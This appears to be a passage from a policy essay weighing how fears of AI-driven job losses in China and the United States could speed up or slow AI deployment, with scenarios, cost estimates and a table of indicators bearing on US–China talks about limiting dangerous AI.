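Pausing uses of AI such as robotaxis to protect jobs would not make the United States and China more likely to agree on limits for dangerous kinds of AI, because it would not address negotiators' concerns about weapons or cyberattacks. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, for reasons unrelated to jobs.

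### If Beijing pays displaced workers and presses on

Frey's argument implies that China could deploy AI faster if it insured people against losing their jobs. Denmark comes closest to what Frey recommends. Employers there can dismiss people fairly easily, but the unemployed get generous benefits and a lot of help with retraining. In China, such a scheme would also have to cover migrants without a local hukou (household registration), so Cai Fang, in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment*, calls for reforming the hukou system as well as welfare.

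Citibank estimates that about 70 million Chinese jobs, or 9.6 percent of the total, are highly exposed to displacement by AI. Even if all these jobs disappeared in the same year, paying each worker 2,000 yuan a month for that year would cost less than 8 percent of 2024 government revenue. Lü Guoquan, the trade union official who suggested a cap on replacing workers, has also pointed to taxes of 0.5 to 3 percent in other countries as a way to fund unemployment benefits. But Xi's dislike of welfare makes such benefits unlikely in the next few years.

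Productivity would probably rise fastest on this path, because firms could automate openly and workers would have less reason to resist. Exports would grow as costs fell. Payments to displaced workers would support spending at home, so China would rely less on foreign buyers than if firms kept all the gains. Vincent Chan, a strategist at Aletheia Capital, fears a "very deflationary economy" if the benefits of AI go to a small group of people with a lot of capital.

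China's armed forces would gain from a richer industrial base and from AI developers with more revenue, although welfare payments would compete with defence for public money. In the United States, rapid growth in China would strengthen calls for tighter chip controls and fewer rules at home. It might also persuade some politicians that better unemployment insurance helps a country compete.

Growth without unrest could make Chinese leaders either less or more willing to agree to limits on AI. They would have little domestic reason to slow down. But limits on training stronger models would still let firms spread the models they already had, so a country doing well from deployment could find such limits easier to accept.

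### If Beijing presses on and then stops

Singer worries most that China's AI plan could succeed too well and disrupt society faster than the state can respond. This could happen without anyone choosing it. Companies might freeze graduate hiring for several years while few people noticed. Then a recession could push large employers into open layoffs. Protests in several cities could lead Beijing to ban whole categories of AI within weeks, much as it shut down private tutoring.

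China's leaders may have less control over the pace of AI adoption than they think. In 2026 thousands of people queued outside technology companies' offices to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their devices, despite official warnings about its security. Qian describes a government that benefits from this momentum but can't really steer it.

A sudden ban would be expensive because firms that had dismissed their accountants could not quickly hire them back. Officials would therefore be more likely to block new uses of AI than to end existing ones. Investors would also become warier of anything that replaced workers. Beijing might exempt exporters, since it would need their earnings in a recession.

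If civilian customers disappeared, military AI could benefit, because the state could hire the researchers and take over the idle chips. American officials who saw only the civilian slump might then underestimate China. Others would press to widen the American lead while they could.

A crisis like this might also be the best opportunity for an agreement, because Chinese leaders would have their own reasons to limit AI and could present a deal as protection for workers. An American president would still want to know whether China had stopped training stronger models or had only stopped using them in offices. Inspectors could in principle count the chips in large data centres, but nobody could check how millions of companies used their software.

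### Job fears in American politics

American workers have less legal protection than Chinese workers but more ways to put pressure on politicians. Most American employers can dismiss people without showing that a contract has become impossible to carry out. In February 2026 Block, a financial technology company, cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, and its chief executive cited AI tools. Chinese companies have mostly avoided announcements like that.

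About three-quarters of American adults fear job losses from AI, according to an average of several polls in Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). The subject was barely on the federal agenda until this year, when the 2026 elections prompted many proposals, including more generous unemployment insurance, public wealth funds and taxes on AI use. Some states have begun to consider "brakes", such as rules that keep a person involved in automated work. Thorbecke wrote in June that Washington still had no plan.

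Unions can't do much to protect these anxious workers. Just under 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to one, and Brookings found that workers in jobs more exposed to AI are less likely to be members. The programmers and office workers most at risk in China are poorly organised too. But Americans can vote against politicians who ignore them, although elections come at fixed dates and laws take time. Chinese officials can privately tell a company to stop its layoffs the same week.

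In one way, American job fears may threaten model development more than Chinese ones do. A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, would take revenue from developers. Americans also blame data centres for speeding up climate change, and a campaign against data centres would slow both the training and the use of models. In China, anger about jobs has so far focused on robotaxi fleets and delivery platforms, while local governments compete to attract AI companies.

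Europe is a warning about protecting particular jobs, because the cost may deter firms from reorganising at all. When SAP, a German software company, restructured around AI in 2024 and shed roughly 8,000 positions, it set aside 2.2 billion euros for buyouts and early retirement, or about 275,000 euros per position. China's penalties are far lower. The court in Hangzhou awarded Zhou about $38,000.

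### Signs that would favour one forecast

Decisions that force officials to give something up are more useful for choosing between the forecasts than new training courses and monitoring systems, because all the forecasts predict more of both.

| What to watch | If fear of unrest slows deployment | If adoption comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi licences, once the faults are fixed | Beijing keeps limits on fleets to protect drivers | Beijing resumes licensing without such limits |
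| Driverless vans in Shandong by the end of 2027 | Officials keep them away from home deliveries | The province reaches 15,000 and lets them deliver to homes |
| Employment risk assessments | Officials delay AI projects that would bring in investment | Officials delay only minor projects |
| Jiangsu's minimum rate of human participation | The province sets a high rate and inspects firms | The province sets no rate, or one that firms already meet |
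| Officials' careers | Layoffs in their area cost them promotion | Missed adoption targets cost them promotion |

Shandong could miss its van target for reasons unrelated to jobs, since Neolix's vehicles already cause traffic jams in Qingdao. Restrictions that applied only to home deliveries would be stronger evidence of concern about jobs, because vans cause the same congestion whether they carry meat to a restaurant or a parcel to a flat.

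A central fund for displaced workers would be the clearest sign that Beijing had chosen compensation, especially if migrants could claim from it where they work. A steep fall in graduate hiring, few recorded layoffs and no new support for people who have never had a job would be the warning signs of a later reversal. Chinese developers' sales to businesses and their spending on training are the figures to watch for competition over the strongest models. If sales fell after new job rules but spending on training did not, Beijing would have slowed deployment without doing much to slow development.
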